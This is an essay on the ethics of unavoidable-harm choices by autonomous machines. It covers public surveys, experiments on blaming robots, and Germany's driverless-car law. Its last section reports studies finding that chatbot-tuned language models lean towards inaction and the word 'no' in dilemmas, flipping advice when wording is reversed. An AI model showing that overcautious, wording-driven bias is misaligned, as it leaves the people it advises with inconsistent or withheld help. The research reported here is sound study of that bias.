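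*Who lives, who dies?* (2019), a poll of more than 21,000 drivers by the AA, a British motoring organisation, found that over a third would rather not consider such decisions until they happen. That is reasonable for a driver, but designers of autonomous machines have to consider them in advance.

People's slower judgements are a better guide to what a car should do than their quick ones, but the surveys that collected the slower judgements gave people different facts from those a car would have. People should take their time to consider what a car ought to do with the information it will have when it must act.

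Suppose a car must hit either a child or an adult, and its software tells them apart correctly 70% of the time. In a hundred such crashes, a rule to spare the child would save 70 children, and a random choice would save 50. The rule would also steer the car into the other 30 children because the software had mistaken them for adults. Someone who favours children might still want the rule, but it is hard to guess how many of the Moral Machine's visitors would have accepted those errors, since the site never showed them an uncertain case. If the software were right only 55% of the time, the rule would save just five more children than chance.

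Impartial rules need less information. To choose randomly, the car has to detect only which paths are open and that each would kill someone. To save the most lives, it has to count people, and to follow an age rule, it also has to classify them by age. This practical argument for impartiality does not depend on anyone's view of whether a child's life matters more.

Surveys can include uncertainty. Krügel and Uhl (2022) showed a representative sample of Germans interactive pictures of ordinary traffic and asked where the car should drive, so respondents distributed risks instead of choosing who would die. The German respondents, like those in the later eight-country survey, did not simply want to avoid collisions.

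### How much say the public should have

Awad and colleagues give a practical reason for consulting the public. If people dislike the rules in driverless cars, they may refuse to buy them or to tolerate them on the road, and even a rule that every ethicist endorsed would be useless. The researchers claim only that policymakers should know what the majority thinks, not that the majority should have the final word. There is also a democratic reason, which is that these cars will put everyone at risk, including people who never ride in one, and it seems wrong to leave the rules entirely to engineers or a committee. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's creators, thought it unfortunate that citizens had no chance to state their preferences when Germany's expert commission disagreed.

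The philosopher John Harris rejected the Moral Machine survey in *The Immoral Machine* (2020), which Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair discuss. He compared it to finding out whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer. Public morality, he argued, develops slowly through history, literature and experience, and the website had replaced it with instant, ill-informed reactions to something like a computer game. He also complained that the website's creators ignored the law. In an English case of 1884, necessity was no defence to murder for two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy to stay alive.

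Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair answer that a democracy can change its laws, and that public preferences may properly influence the change as long as the result respects constitutional rights. They agree that majorities can be wrong but say moral philosophers can be too, citing a study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, which found no evidence that any level of philosophical expertise reduces the influence of a question's wording or order on moral judgements.

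This is a fair reply to anyone who would leave the matter to philosophers, but it does not make the public's answers more reliable. Harris's complaint about unconsidered reactions was partly correct. A change of wording moved support for equal treatment by as much as 27 points. Moral Machine visitors favoured people of high status in the dilemmas but, when given a slider, said that status should not count. They also spared criminals less often than dogs. A government that wrote the dilemma answers into law would enforce a bias that many of the same people reject. If that bias comes from living in unequal countries, as the correlation with inequality may suggest, the law would also help to preserve that inequality.

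Majorities can also vote to shift danger onto others. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair imagine a population that is 70% elderly and votes for cars to spare the elderly over the young. They accept that we need some way to dismiss such a preference. Passengers who want their own cars to protect them raise a similar difficulty.

It therefore seems best to let the public choose between rules that do not single anyone out. Reasonable people differ on whether a car should break a tie by staying in its lane or by choosing randomly, and neither rule denies anyone equal standing. In a sample of 102 people, 76% accepted inaction and 67% accepted random choice, which is useful evidence, though a government would want a much larger sample. No level of public support could justify a rule to hit the homeless person.

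Age is the difficult case because people still preferred to save children when they answered with sliders, and most answers in the survey by Paulo and colleagues also favoured the child. Everyone who lives long enough is young and then old, so a rule that spares the young does not permanently favour one group of people over another, as a rule about status might. Awad and colleagues warn of a strong backlash when a driverless car sacrifices a child. Officials who forbid distinctions by age, as Germany's guidelines do, should therefore explain their reasons before such a crash, and they could start by explaining that a car may not be able to tell who is a child.

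## How people blame a robot that acts and one that does nothing

People may judge a machine differently from a human who makes the same choice. Since 2015, psychologists have tested this by describing the same dilemma to many people and changing only whether a human or a robot faces it.

### The repairman and the repair robot

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015). In their story, four miners are on a train that has lost its brakes and is heading for a wall. A repairman, or in the other version an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", can switch the train onto a side rail, where it will slow down but kill a miner working there.

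Participants blamed the human more for diverting the train than for leaving it alone, but blamed the robot about equally for either. According to a summary in *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023), they also judged inaction more wrong than action for the robot, and action more wrong than inaction for the human. The 2015 paper states its conclusion in its subtitle, that people apply different moral norms to humans and robots.

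Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), added drawings to find out whether the robot's appearance mattered. They ran three online experiments, with 633, 941 and 423 people. Each participant read about one agent making one decision, then moved a slider to show how much blame it deserved. The table gives average blame from the first and third experiments. (In the third, the agent stops the train by dropping a heavy cart onto the tracks.)

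| Experiment | Agent | Blame for acting | Blame for not acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Human | 47.9 | 27.8 |
| First | Mechanical-looking robot | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Third, no picture | Human | 53.0 | 22.3 |
| Third, no picture | Robot | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Third, with picture | Human | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| Third, with picture | Mechanical-looking robot | 33.6 | 38.7 |

People blamed the human 18 to 31 points more for acting than for not acting, but blamed the robot at most 7 points more for not acting than for acting. So the difference comes mostly from how harshly people judge a human who kills one person to save four, and much less from their blame for a robot that does nothing.

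Between 23% and 36% of participants in each experiment rejected the idea of blaming a machine, often by setting the slider to zero, which lowered the machines' average blame ratings. The pattern in the first and third experiments held when Malle and Scheutz excluded these people.

People blamed a robot drawn to look like a person more for acting than for doing nothing, as they did the human. Malle and Scheutz tentatively conclude that people find the sacrifice more acceptable only from a mechanical-looking robot. The evidence for this is thin. In the first experiment, the difference between the two robots could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.11). In the second and largest experiment, people blamed every agent more for acting. The 2015 finding about wrongness did not clearly recur in any of the three experiments.

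The difference between the human and the mechanical robot also depended on the story's wording. It disappeared when the story in the first experiment described directing the train "toward the single miner" instead of switching it onto the side rail.

In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021), participants in both Japan and the United States judged a robot more negatively than a human for doing nothing, according to Sundvall and colleagues. Komatsu and colleagues argued that people find a human's inaction easier to understand. That is plausible, since a repairman may freeze or recoil from killing someone, whereas people may wonder why anyone would put a robot in charge of a switch it will not use.

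### A strike that endangers a child

If people simply wanted machines to sacrifice one person for the greater good, they should also want a machine to launch a missile that may kill a child but will stop a terrorist attack. *AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, tested this prediction with a story based on the film *Eye in the Sky*. Military commanders have approved a missile strike on terrorists who are preparing a suicide bombing, but the blast would endanger a child. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI then either launches the strike or cancels it.

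The first of three studies by Malle and colleagues had 720 participants. The researchers excluded anyone who denied that the machine could be a moral agent, which was 51% of those who read about the drone and 29% of those who read about the AI. Among the rest, 26% thought the pilot was wrong to cancel and 15% thought he was wrong to launch. For the machines, more people objected to launching (28%) than to cancelling (20%). Ratings of blame followed a similar pattern.

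In the mine dilemma, people judged a human more harshly for killing one person to save others, but here they judged a human more harshly for refusing to risk doing so. A general preference for self-sacrificing humans or calculating robots can't explain both results.

Malle and colleagues considered two explanations. People might think that the pilot has a stronger duty to launch than the machines do, or they might accept different excuses from him. In two further studies, participants said what the agent should do before they learned what it did. Between 80% and 83% supported launching, whether the agent was the pilot, the drone or the AI, so a difference in duty could not explain the difference in blame.

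People seem to excuse a pilot who launches because his commanders approved it, while a pilot who cancels is defying them. When the story gave the pilot full authority to decide, the extra blame for cancelling fell from over 20 points to 8.5, though the drop was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). With the word "autonomous" mostly removed from the story, people no longer judged the drone significantly differently from the pilot.

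Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, reviewed such research and concluded that people apply the same norms to humans and machines when asked how each should decide. This conclusion differs considerably from the 2015 paper's subtitle and better fits the evidence from the strike.

### Two drunken boaters and a fisherman

Sundvall and colleagues open their paper with the film *I, Robot*, in which a robot rescues the detective Del Spooner from a sinking car and leaves a 12-year-old child to drown because the child is less likely to survive. Spooner distrusts robots from then on. The robot went to the person with the better chance, which is much the same rule that seemed most defensible for the harbour robot. A machine can therefore follow a defensible rule and still lose the trust of the person it saves.

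Their own experiments focused on guilt rather than the odds of survival. On a cold autumn day, two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat. All three fall into the water and drift apart. A human or robot lifeguard has time to rescue either the two boaters or the fisherman, but not both. Doing nothing is not an option in the story.

In the first experiment, 216 Finnish speakers rated their approval on a seven-point scale. They approved of the robot's decision about one point more when it saved the fisherman than when it saved the boaters. For the human lifeguard, the gap was 0.31 points, small enough to be due to chance. Participants therefore preferred the robot to save fewer lives, the opposite of what one might expect from the mine experiments.

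Next, Sundvall and colleagues tested whether something other than guilt explained the preference for saving the fisherman, such as resentment of motorboat owners for being rich. In an experiment with only one boater, describing him as high-status made people slightly keener to save the fisherman, but his guilt had a much larger effect.

The story also appeared in a web survey run by Yle, Finland's public broadcaster, which drew about 19,000 people. Everyone judged a robot, so the survey could not compare judgments of robots and humans. When the boaters were drunk, the average acceptability of saving the fisherman was 6.32 out of 7, compared with 2.94 for saving the boaters. When a motor failure caused the crash, the figures were 4.93 and 5.10, so with nobody at fault, respondents barely preferred saving the two boaters to saving the one fisherman. They always saw the drunken version first,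 which may have influenced their answers.

Three larger experiments varied who was drunk. Participants judged either a human lifeguard or an android, a robot with a human-like body and mind. The table shows how many points less acceptable participants rated each choice when the android made it.

| Participants | Who was drunk | Saves the fisherman | Saves the two boaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 912 English speakers | Fisherman | 0.69 | n/a |
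| 912 English speakers | Boaters | n/a | 0.06 |
| 811 Czechs | Fisherman | 0.76 | n/a |
| 811 Czechs | Boaters | n/a | 0.40 |
| 915 English speakers | Everyone or nobody | 0.49 | 0.05 |

The android's largest penalties came when it saved one drunk fisherman and left two sober boaters to drown, a choice that is worse on both counts. When guilt was equal, people preferred saving the two boaters, and the android lost approval, relative to the human, only for saving the one. (The 0.05 and 0.06 in the table are too small to distinguish from zero.)

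Sundvall and colleagues combined the seven experiments that compared humans and robots, which had 3,752 participants in total. They found that people judged a robot more harshly than a human for saving the guilty party, by 0.29 standard deviations, a fairly small difference. There was no clear difference for saving the innocent party. People seem to want much the same things from both lifeguards but forgive the human more readily for a bad choice. Sundvall and colleagues suggest that people can sympathise with a human who has to make a terrible decision, and may also consider the risk he runs in the water.

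### Why it matters that the lifeguard had to act

In the mine experiments, the robot that leaves the switch alone both lets four people die instead of one and fails to act. People might blame it for either, so the experiments cannot show whether people want robots to save the most lives or just want them to do something.

Both the lifeguard's options are rescues, so idleness cannot explain any difference between them. When guilt was equal, people still rated the android lower for saving one person instead of two, so at least some of the demand that robots save more lives is real. But that demand is weak enough for guilt to override, and a researcher with only the mine results could easily have overestimated it.

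The lifeguard experiments don't show how much of the blame in the mine was for doing nothing, because too much else changed. The mine is a sacrificial dilemma and the lake is a rescue dilemma, so the lifeguard never has to kill anyone. The mine also sets four lives against one, while the lake sets two against one. A cleaner test would keep the mine and reverse the default, so that the train is heading for the single miner and would kill four if the robot diverted it. If people object to doing nothing in itself, they should still blame a robot that leaves the switch alone, even though this saves more lives.

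These experiments also do not cover every way of doing nothing. In Malle and Scheutz's story, the robot "decides" not to divert the train. People might judge that deliberate choice quite differently from the indecision of Winfield's robot, which kept turning round and saved nobody, or from the inaction of a robot that called a human and got no answer.

### Studies that disagree

Other researchers have found no difference in how much people blame humans and machines. In *Who's to Blame?* (2025), Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 participants, using stories about automated driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine both act autonomously. People blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, and in the first two studies they blamed a machine no more than a human for doing so.

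This supports Sundvall and colleagues' conclusion that people care mainly about the norm, but not their conclusion that people judge a robot more harshly for breaking it. The three studies had a total of 628 participants and could have missed a difference as small as the one in the lifeguard experiments. Sundvall and colleagues also did not find the difference in their own 446-person experiment with a single boater. They suggest that people may judge all agents alike when the right choice is obvious.

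The findings on appearance conflict too. In the mine, people judged the human-looking robot much as they judged a human. In one of the lifeguard experiments, people judged the android differently from the human, but judged a drone without independent thought about the same as the human. A follow-up gave independent thought to the drone instead of the android, and people judged both robots more harshly than the human for saving the boaters. Neither looks nor apparent intelligence explains all of these results, so it would be unwise to choose a robot's body in the hope of reducing blame.

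Medicine is another exception to the idea that people want machines to act. Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, in *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (2025), ran eight experiments with 5,837 participants, mostly about unconscious patients on life support. People approved less of a decision to withdraw life support when an AI doctor made it than when a human doctor did, but they approved no less of an AI's decision to keep it on. The gap also disappeared when the doctor ended a patient's life at the patient's request. People thought the AI was less competent and its decisions harder to explain, which accounted for part of the gap.

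These cases don't have the mine's deadline, but they suggest that what people want from a machine depends on the setting. People criticized the AI doctor least when it left things as they were, which in the mine would have meant leaving the switch alone.

Some of the blame may also come from the way researchers describe the robot. A story in which a robot "decides" to let four miners die may lead people to treat it as a person. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) reports seven experiments on this effect. When the stories described the robot in mental terms, participants held it more responsible for bad results than for good ones. After the researchers removed that language and clarified the question about responsibility, the pattern reversed, and participants gave more praise for good results.

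People may be less willing to blame or punish a robot they meet in person. Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021) found in *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots* that participants in a laboratory were unwilling to blame or punish a robot, and concluded that people are more likely to punish robots online than offline. Most of the experiments on the mine, the strike and the lifeguard took place online, so they may overstate how readily a bereaved family would blame the machine itself.

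### From blame to a rule for the robot

None of this settles whether inaction is wrong. Blame depends partly on what people expect of an agent and which excuses they accept from it. In the strike experiments, people agreed on what the pilot and the machines should do but still blamed them differently. In the mine dilemma, a change of wording removed the difference between human and robot, even though the outcomes for the miners stayed the same. Such changes can affect how people react to a decision without making the decision better or worse.

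The preference for saving the innocent fisherman may be different, because it was very strong and appeared in several countries. Its motive is also respectable. Sundvall and colleagues argue that people mainly wanted to protect the innocent, because when all the fishermen were drunk, people preferred saving two to saving one, which they would be unlikely to do if they wanted to punish the guilty. The preference is therefore worth taking seriously, but a rule based on it would save one person instead of two every time it applied.

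The rule would also require the robot to know who was at fault. Participants learned this from the story, but a real lifeguard robot might have seen only the last few seconds before the crash. Suppose it counts an innocent person as 1 and a guilty one as 0.3, and everyone has the same chance of surviving a rescue. If it is 80% sure that the two boaters caused the crash, each counts as (0.8 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 1) = 0.44. Together they count as 0.88, less than the fisherman's 1, so the robot saves him. If it is only 60% sure, they count as 1.16 and it saves the boaters. The robot's choice of whom to save would depend on how well it could judge fault in a boating accident, which seems a good reason to leave guilt out of its rule.

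The designers should still expect anger if the robot saves two drunk boaters and the fisherman drowns, and some of that anger may be directed at the robot instead of its manufacturer. In their third study, Meier and colleagues found that the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, whether it was a human or a machine. They did not test a robot and its manufacturer, but if the same pattern holds, a family that blames the robot will blame the company less, even though only the company can compensate them or change the rule.

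## Germany's law on crashes a driverless car cannot avoid

In 2021, Germany became the first country to pass a law on what a driverless car should do when it cannot avoid endangering somebody's life. The law prohibits choosing between people by their personal characteristics but leaves most other ways of choosing open. When a machine's rule is set by law, a family that wants to change it may have to go to the legislature.

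### What the Ethics Commission decided

The law grew out of a report by the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a group of 14 experts appointed by the transport minister. A former constitutional judge chaired it, and its members included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop, and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. Three of its 20 rules deal with unavoidable harm:

- **Rule 7:** Protecting human life comes before protecting animals or property.
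- **Rule 8:** A real dilemma, such as one life against another, depends on the actual situation. Nobody can clearly standardise such decisions or program them in a way that is "ethically unquestionable".
- **Rule 9:** Distinctions by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution are strictly prohibited, and so is offsetting victims against one another. General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". People involved in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not.

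The commission knew that even rule 7 could go wrong, since a car that damages a road tanker to avoid injuring someone might cause an oil spill. It adopted the rule anyway because cars could not yet predict such consequences, and a simple rule that engineers could use would prevent the most harm in most cases.

Rule 8 relies on a distinction in German criminal law between acting unlawfully and being culpable. In 1951, the legal scholar Hans Welzel imagined a railway official who diverts a runaway freight wagon from a full passenger train onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Welzel thought the official was not culpable. The commission agreed that a driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully but might not be culpable. A court reaches such a verdict afterwards, about one person in one situation, and the commission doubted that anyone could turn it into a program written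 in advance.

### Reducing numbers without offsetting victims

Rule 9 seems to contradict itself. If a car programmed to reduce injuries must hit either three people or one, it will hit the one, which looks very much like offsetting one life against three.

The commission answers that when programmers write the software, nobody knows who the victims will be. If the program lowers every road user's risk equally, it is in everyone's interest at that point, including the people it later kills. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

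Suppose three people are on one path and one is on the other, and a car with no brakes is equally likely to be heading for either. If the car always holds its course, each of the four has a 50% chance of dying. If it is programmed to always hit the smaller group, only the person standing alone dies. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the four then has a 25% chance of dying instead of 50%. But for a postman who always walks alone, the risk would rise from 50% to 100%. The program does not lower everyone's risk equally, so the commission's argument fails for him.

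The commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It classed any killing by an autonomous vehicle as wrong, even in an emergency. It added that if several people are already in imminent danger, it seems reasonable to choose the action that leads to the fewest deaths. The members could not agree on this and recommended further study.

### The ruling on hijacked aircraft

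The ban on offsetting follows the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. A 2005 law had allowed the defence minister to have a hijacked aircraft shot down if the hijackers were going to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop them. Six people challenged the law, arguing that it let the state deliberately kill victims of a crime.

The court struck the law down, partly because the constitution did not allow the armed forces to use military weapons in such an emergency. The more famous reason was that the law violated human dignity. Parliament may limit the right to life by law, but the state may not treat people as mere objects, as it would by killing innocent passengers as a means of saving others. The court rejected the argument that the passengers were "doomed anyway", holding that a life has the same protection however little of it is left. The state must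 also protect people on the ground, but only by constitutional means.

The judges' second reason was that the minister would have to decide in a hurry and without reliable facts. Fighter pilots can see little of what is happening inside an airliner, messages from the cabin pass through several people, and the situation can change within seconds. In January 2003, an armed man in a stolen aircraft circled over Frankfurt and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. It took about half an hour to establish that he was confused and acting alone, and he then landed.

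The court thought that the state could shoot down an aircraft carrying only attackers. The attackers can show that they are harmless by turning away or landing, so they are responsible for any doubt about their intentions. Passengers cannot clear up that doubt. A pedestrian whom a car's sensors detect poorly likewise cannot clear up the uncertainty about her, which is a further reason not to discount the risk to her.

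In TUM's interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, a member of the commission argued that the ruling does not forbid programming cars to reduce casualties, because the people on the plane are identifiable, whereas programmers do not know who a car's victims will be. This argument is not quite convincing, because the aircraft law was also a general rule that parliament passed before anyone had boarded.

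A better distinction is that shooting down an airliner kills almost everyone aboard, while a swerving car usually creates only a risk of death. The European Court of Human Rights gave weight to a similar point when it accepted Russian forces' use of gas to end a siege in a Moscow theatre because the hostages had a real chance of surviving. Unlike a swerve, however, the gas was also meant to rescue the people it endangered. The distinction weakens as the swerve becomes more likely to kill.

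### The wording of section 1e

Parliament added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act, a law that dates from 1909. According to the official German text, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), a driverless car must have an accident-avoidance system that:

- is designed to avoid and reduce damage;
- takes account of the importance of different legally protected interests when it cannot avoid damaging one or another of them, with human life as the highest priority;
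- provides for "no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics" when it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another.

An English summary by the Library of Congress (2021) adds "such as age, sex, and physical or mental constitution" to the last requirement. Those words are not in the section, but they resemble a passage in the government's reasons for the bill, printed in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). That passage introduces the characteristics with *etwa* ("for instance"), so they are only examples and the ban can cover others.

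Parliament left out both the commission's ban on weighing victims against one another and its permission to program cars to reduce the number of victims. The government explained that any list of particular dilemmas would have gaps, so the law should only set a general framework for programmers.

Section 1e is more specific about a car that cannot continue safely. The car must enter a minimal risk condition if it could go on only by breaking traffic law, reaches the limits of its abilities, develops a relevant fault or loses its radio link. The act defines this condition as stopping in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on, to give the greatest possible safety to passengers, other road users and third parties. (The government's draft had not mentioned passengers.) The Cruise taxi that dragged a woman along a San Francisco street would not have met this definition, but its software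 was no longer tracking her and might have calculated that it did.

The car can also suggest a manoeuvre, such as driving round a crashed vehicle on the wrong side of the road, to a remote human called the technical supervisor. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must stop safely instead of carrying it out. A rule like this might have kept the Waymo car in Austin behind the school bus, if its software had detected the danger.

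None of this helps much in a forced choice. A car without working brakes may be unable to stop. According to the Bundestag document, the car must deal with sudden disturbances by itself, so it cannot leave the choice to the supervisor.

### European and United Nations rules

Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which the European Commission adopted in August 2022, sets similar rules for approving fully automated vehicles. When a risk to one life or another is unavoidable, the system may not weight people by personal characteristics. It also may not prioritize protecting people inside the vehicle over people outside it. A German decree from the same year contains a similar provision, nicknamed the "Mercedes rule" after the remarks attributed to Christoph von Hugo.

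Under the EU rules, a car's strategy for avoiding collisions should also take account of how vulnerable road users are. This presumably refers to their physical protection, since a cyclist has less than a lorry driver. If it also covered an old man's greater frailty, it would conflict with the ban on using personal characteristics. Like section 1e, the EU rules do not specify whether a car may hit one person to spare three.

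In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The EU, the United States, China, Japan and Britain backed them, and a UN official expected them to take effect in January 2027 (The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). Manufacturers will have to test their systems credibly, submit to safety audits, monitor performance and provide evidence that a system "poses no unreasonable risk". These requirements could make forced choices rarer, but they do not include rules for whom a car should spare.

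Many of the countries involved, though not the United States, Canada or China, will also let manufacturers sell cars made in any of the others without further controls. A country that wants its own rule for unavoidable crashes may therefore need to persuade the others to adopt it.

### Three crashes

In each of these invented crashes, a driverless car's brakes fail on a German street.

If a driverless car is heading for a woman of 30 and can avoid her only by swerving into a man of 70, German law prohibits it from using her younger age as a reason to spare her, though most of the Moral Machine's visitors would have wanted it to. The law does not specify what the car should do instead, so the manufacturer still has to pick an impartial rule, such as staying on course or choosing at random.

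Now suppose the same impact would give the man a 60% chance of dying and the woman 40%, purely because of their ages. The duty to reduce damage seems to favour sparing him, but the car would have to use his age to determine that. The ban on using personal characteristics probably takes priority, since it applies specifically to choices between lives. If the chances differed because the car would hit one of them at a higher speed, the car could take that into account.

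A driverless car might be heading for three people and able to avoid them only by swerving onto the pavement, where it would kill one person. *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, a guide by the law firm CMS, notes that the law does not explicitly prohibit "quantitative assessments", which would include counting the people on each path. The duty to reduce damage supports swerving. The commission's rules against offsetting victims and sacrificing uninvolved people weigh against it, but neither rule is in section 1e. Most German legal scholars think the constitution itself prohibits offsetting lives, so a court might forbid the swerve anyway.

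The answer is clearer if the car will hit all four people unless it steers. Steering left would kill the three, and steering right would kill the one. Steering right therefore saves three people without endangering anyone who was safe, and in this kind of case the commission was inclined to choose the fewest deaths.

**The owner's child against a stranger.** Both are crossing the road, and the car recognises the girl by her phone. Section 1e does not define "personal characteristics", and one could argue that being the owner's daughter is a relationship and not a characteristic. Age and sex stay the same whichever car is approaching, whereas she is the owner's daughter only in relation to this one. But the listed characteristics are only examples, and the ban would achieve little if owners could buy priority for their families. A court would therefore probably count the relationship, and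 for the same reasons it should count being an acquaintance. (The harbour robot is not a motor vehicle, so the act does not cover it.)

If the girl is in the back seat instead, the decree and the EU rules prohibit the car from protecting the stranger's life less than hers, but they do not require it to sacrifice her. If the risks are equal, the law again provides no rule for choosing between them.

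### Whether silence works as an inaction rule

Parliament did not require cars to stay on course. In the second crash, one manufacturer's car might stay in its lane and kill three people, while another's might swerve and kill one. Both companies could plausibly declare that their cars comply with section 1e.

A cautious company would probably program its cars to stay in the lane. If a car swerved onto the pavement, the company would have to defend steering towards someone who had been safe, and many constitutional lawyers would say that it had offset one life against another. Because the law leaves the choice open, cars could end up following a rule of inaction that parliament never voted for. Officials could find out whether this was happening, because owners must store data from accidents, near misses and unplanned swerves, and the federal motor authority is allowed to collect it.

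Some scholars think the state should not authorise cars to decide whom to hit by counting lives. The legal scholar von Ungern-Sternberg (2019), in *Tod durch Algorithmus?*, raises the concern that letting algorithms make life-and-death decisions could seem to endorse the idea that lives have unequal value. Iris Eisenberger, writing about Austrian law, argues that programming a car to kill the smallest number of people would violate human dignity.

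Critics who find the law incomplete object that it leaves life-and-death decisions to private companies. They point out that the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to take reasonable precautions against deadly risks, and that three people who die because a car held its lane also had a right to life. Eric Hilgendorf, who chaired the commission's working group on unavoidable harm, suspects that once such choices are no longer hypothetical, lawyers will be unable to maintain that one life counts as much as any number of lives.

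The critics seem right that parliament should have decided instead of letting each company choose. If swerving into the one person violates human dignity, the law should prohibit it. Otherwise, the duty to reduce damage is a strong reason for the law to require it.

If the law stays silent, the first court to rule on such a crash could in effect set the rule for thousands of cars, since they may all run the same program, and it would do so after people had already died. A verdict on one human driver need not determine what the next driver does. The best defence of silence is that courts can judge hard cases afterwards, as they do with human drivers. The Constitutional Court did something similar in 2006 when it left open whether someone who shot down an airliner would be criminally liable.

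## Language models told to answer yes or no

German law can regulate how a driverless car chooses in a crash because engineers write its software. Nobody writes a crash rule for a language model, whose answers come mostly from its training. Researchers usually test what a model would do by describing a dilemma and telling it to answer "yes" or "no". Many models seem biased towards doing nothing, but some of them may only be biased towards the word "no".

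### The injured deer

A model that recommends inaction may prefer the outcome that inaction brings. To rule this out, researchers pose the same dilemma twice, reversing the default outcome the second time. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, give the example of a driver who has hit a deer. The deer is lying in the road, badly injured and suffering, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely.

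| Default | Question to the driver | Result of answering "no" |
|---|---|---|
| The friend waits for the driver's word | Will you have your friend kill the deer? | The deer goes on suffering |
| The friend is about to kill the deer | Will you stop your friend? | The deer dies quickly |

Someone who wants to end the deer's suffering answers "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, while someone who wants the deer left alive answers "no" and then "yes". A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in one version and die in the other, and its answers have only the driver's inaction in common. Lee and colleagues count only this pair of answers as omission bias, and they call answering "yes" both times action bias.

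The word "bias" may be unfair to some of these answers. Someone who thinks, with Foot, that causing harm needs more justification than allowing it could answer "no" twice without contradiction if the two outcomes seem about equally bad. Lee and colleagues accept that their measure does not show whether action or inaction is better. But they also describe a model that advises letting an operation go ahead if it is already scheduled, and advises against arranging it if it is not. This pair of answers is much harder to defend, because the patient and the risks are the same in both versions.

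### How models compare with people

In the first study in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4 Turbo from 2023, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 from 2024). Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow an assisted suicide, and nine set self-interest against the good of a group. In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

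The models were also more altruistic when altruism required no action. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who hates a job that helps a lot of people. In questions like this, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

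A second study, with 474 people, confirmed the omission bias and found that most of the models also leaned towards the word "no". For example, if your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call, a model might answer "no" both when you ask whether to leave the call and help and when you ask whether to stay on the call. Cheung and colleagues then tested 491 people on everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. Reversing the question in this way changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points and the models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points.

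To look for the cause, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The first had only its initial training on text, the second was the chatbot Meta had tuned for the public, and the third, called Centaur, had been tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed the two biases. This is good evidence that tuning a model to be a chatbot can produce them, though it comes from one family of models. Maier told Dolan that developers can't detect such biases just by having people rate a model's replies. Someone reading one sensible-looking reply can't tell that the model would have given the opposite advice if the question had been worded the other way round.

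### Omission bias in thirteen models

Cheung and colleagues measured omission bias with only 13 moral dilemmas. Lee and colleagues built a larger test, called OMIT, from 680 ambiguous dilemmas in an earlier collection. They had GPT-5 rewrite each one as a pair with opposite defaults. Another model then answered every pair five times, each time following a different moral theory, such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics. Lee and colleagues kept the 218 pairs in which at least two theories consistently favoured opposite outcomes.

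They tested eight models, and later five more. The table gives the percentage of pairs in each category.

| Model | Released | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 2025 | 55 | 1 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 49 | 5 | 46 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 45 | 2 | 53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 | 30 | 5 | 66 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2026 | 27 | 8 | 64 |
| GLM-4.6 | 2025 | 25 | 2 | 73 |
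| DeepSeek Chat | Version not given | 22 | 2 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 18 | under 1 | 82 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 2026 | 17 | 1 | 82 |
| Grok 4.3 | 2026 | 12 | 15 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | 11 | 5 | 84 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | 6 | 23 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 6 | 9 | 85 |

The figure after some names is the model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In all three families with two sizes, the larger model showed less omission bias. Newer models did not always do better, and neither did models with low rates of omission bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, had one of the lowest rates but recommended action in both versions of almost a quarter of the pairs.

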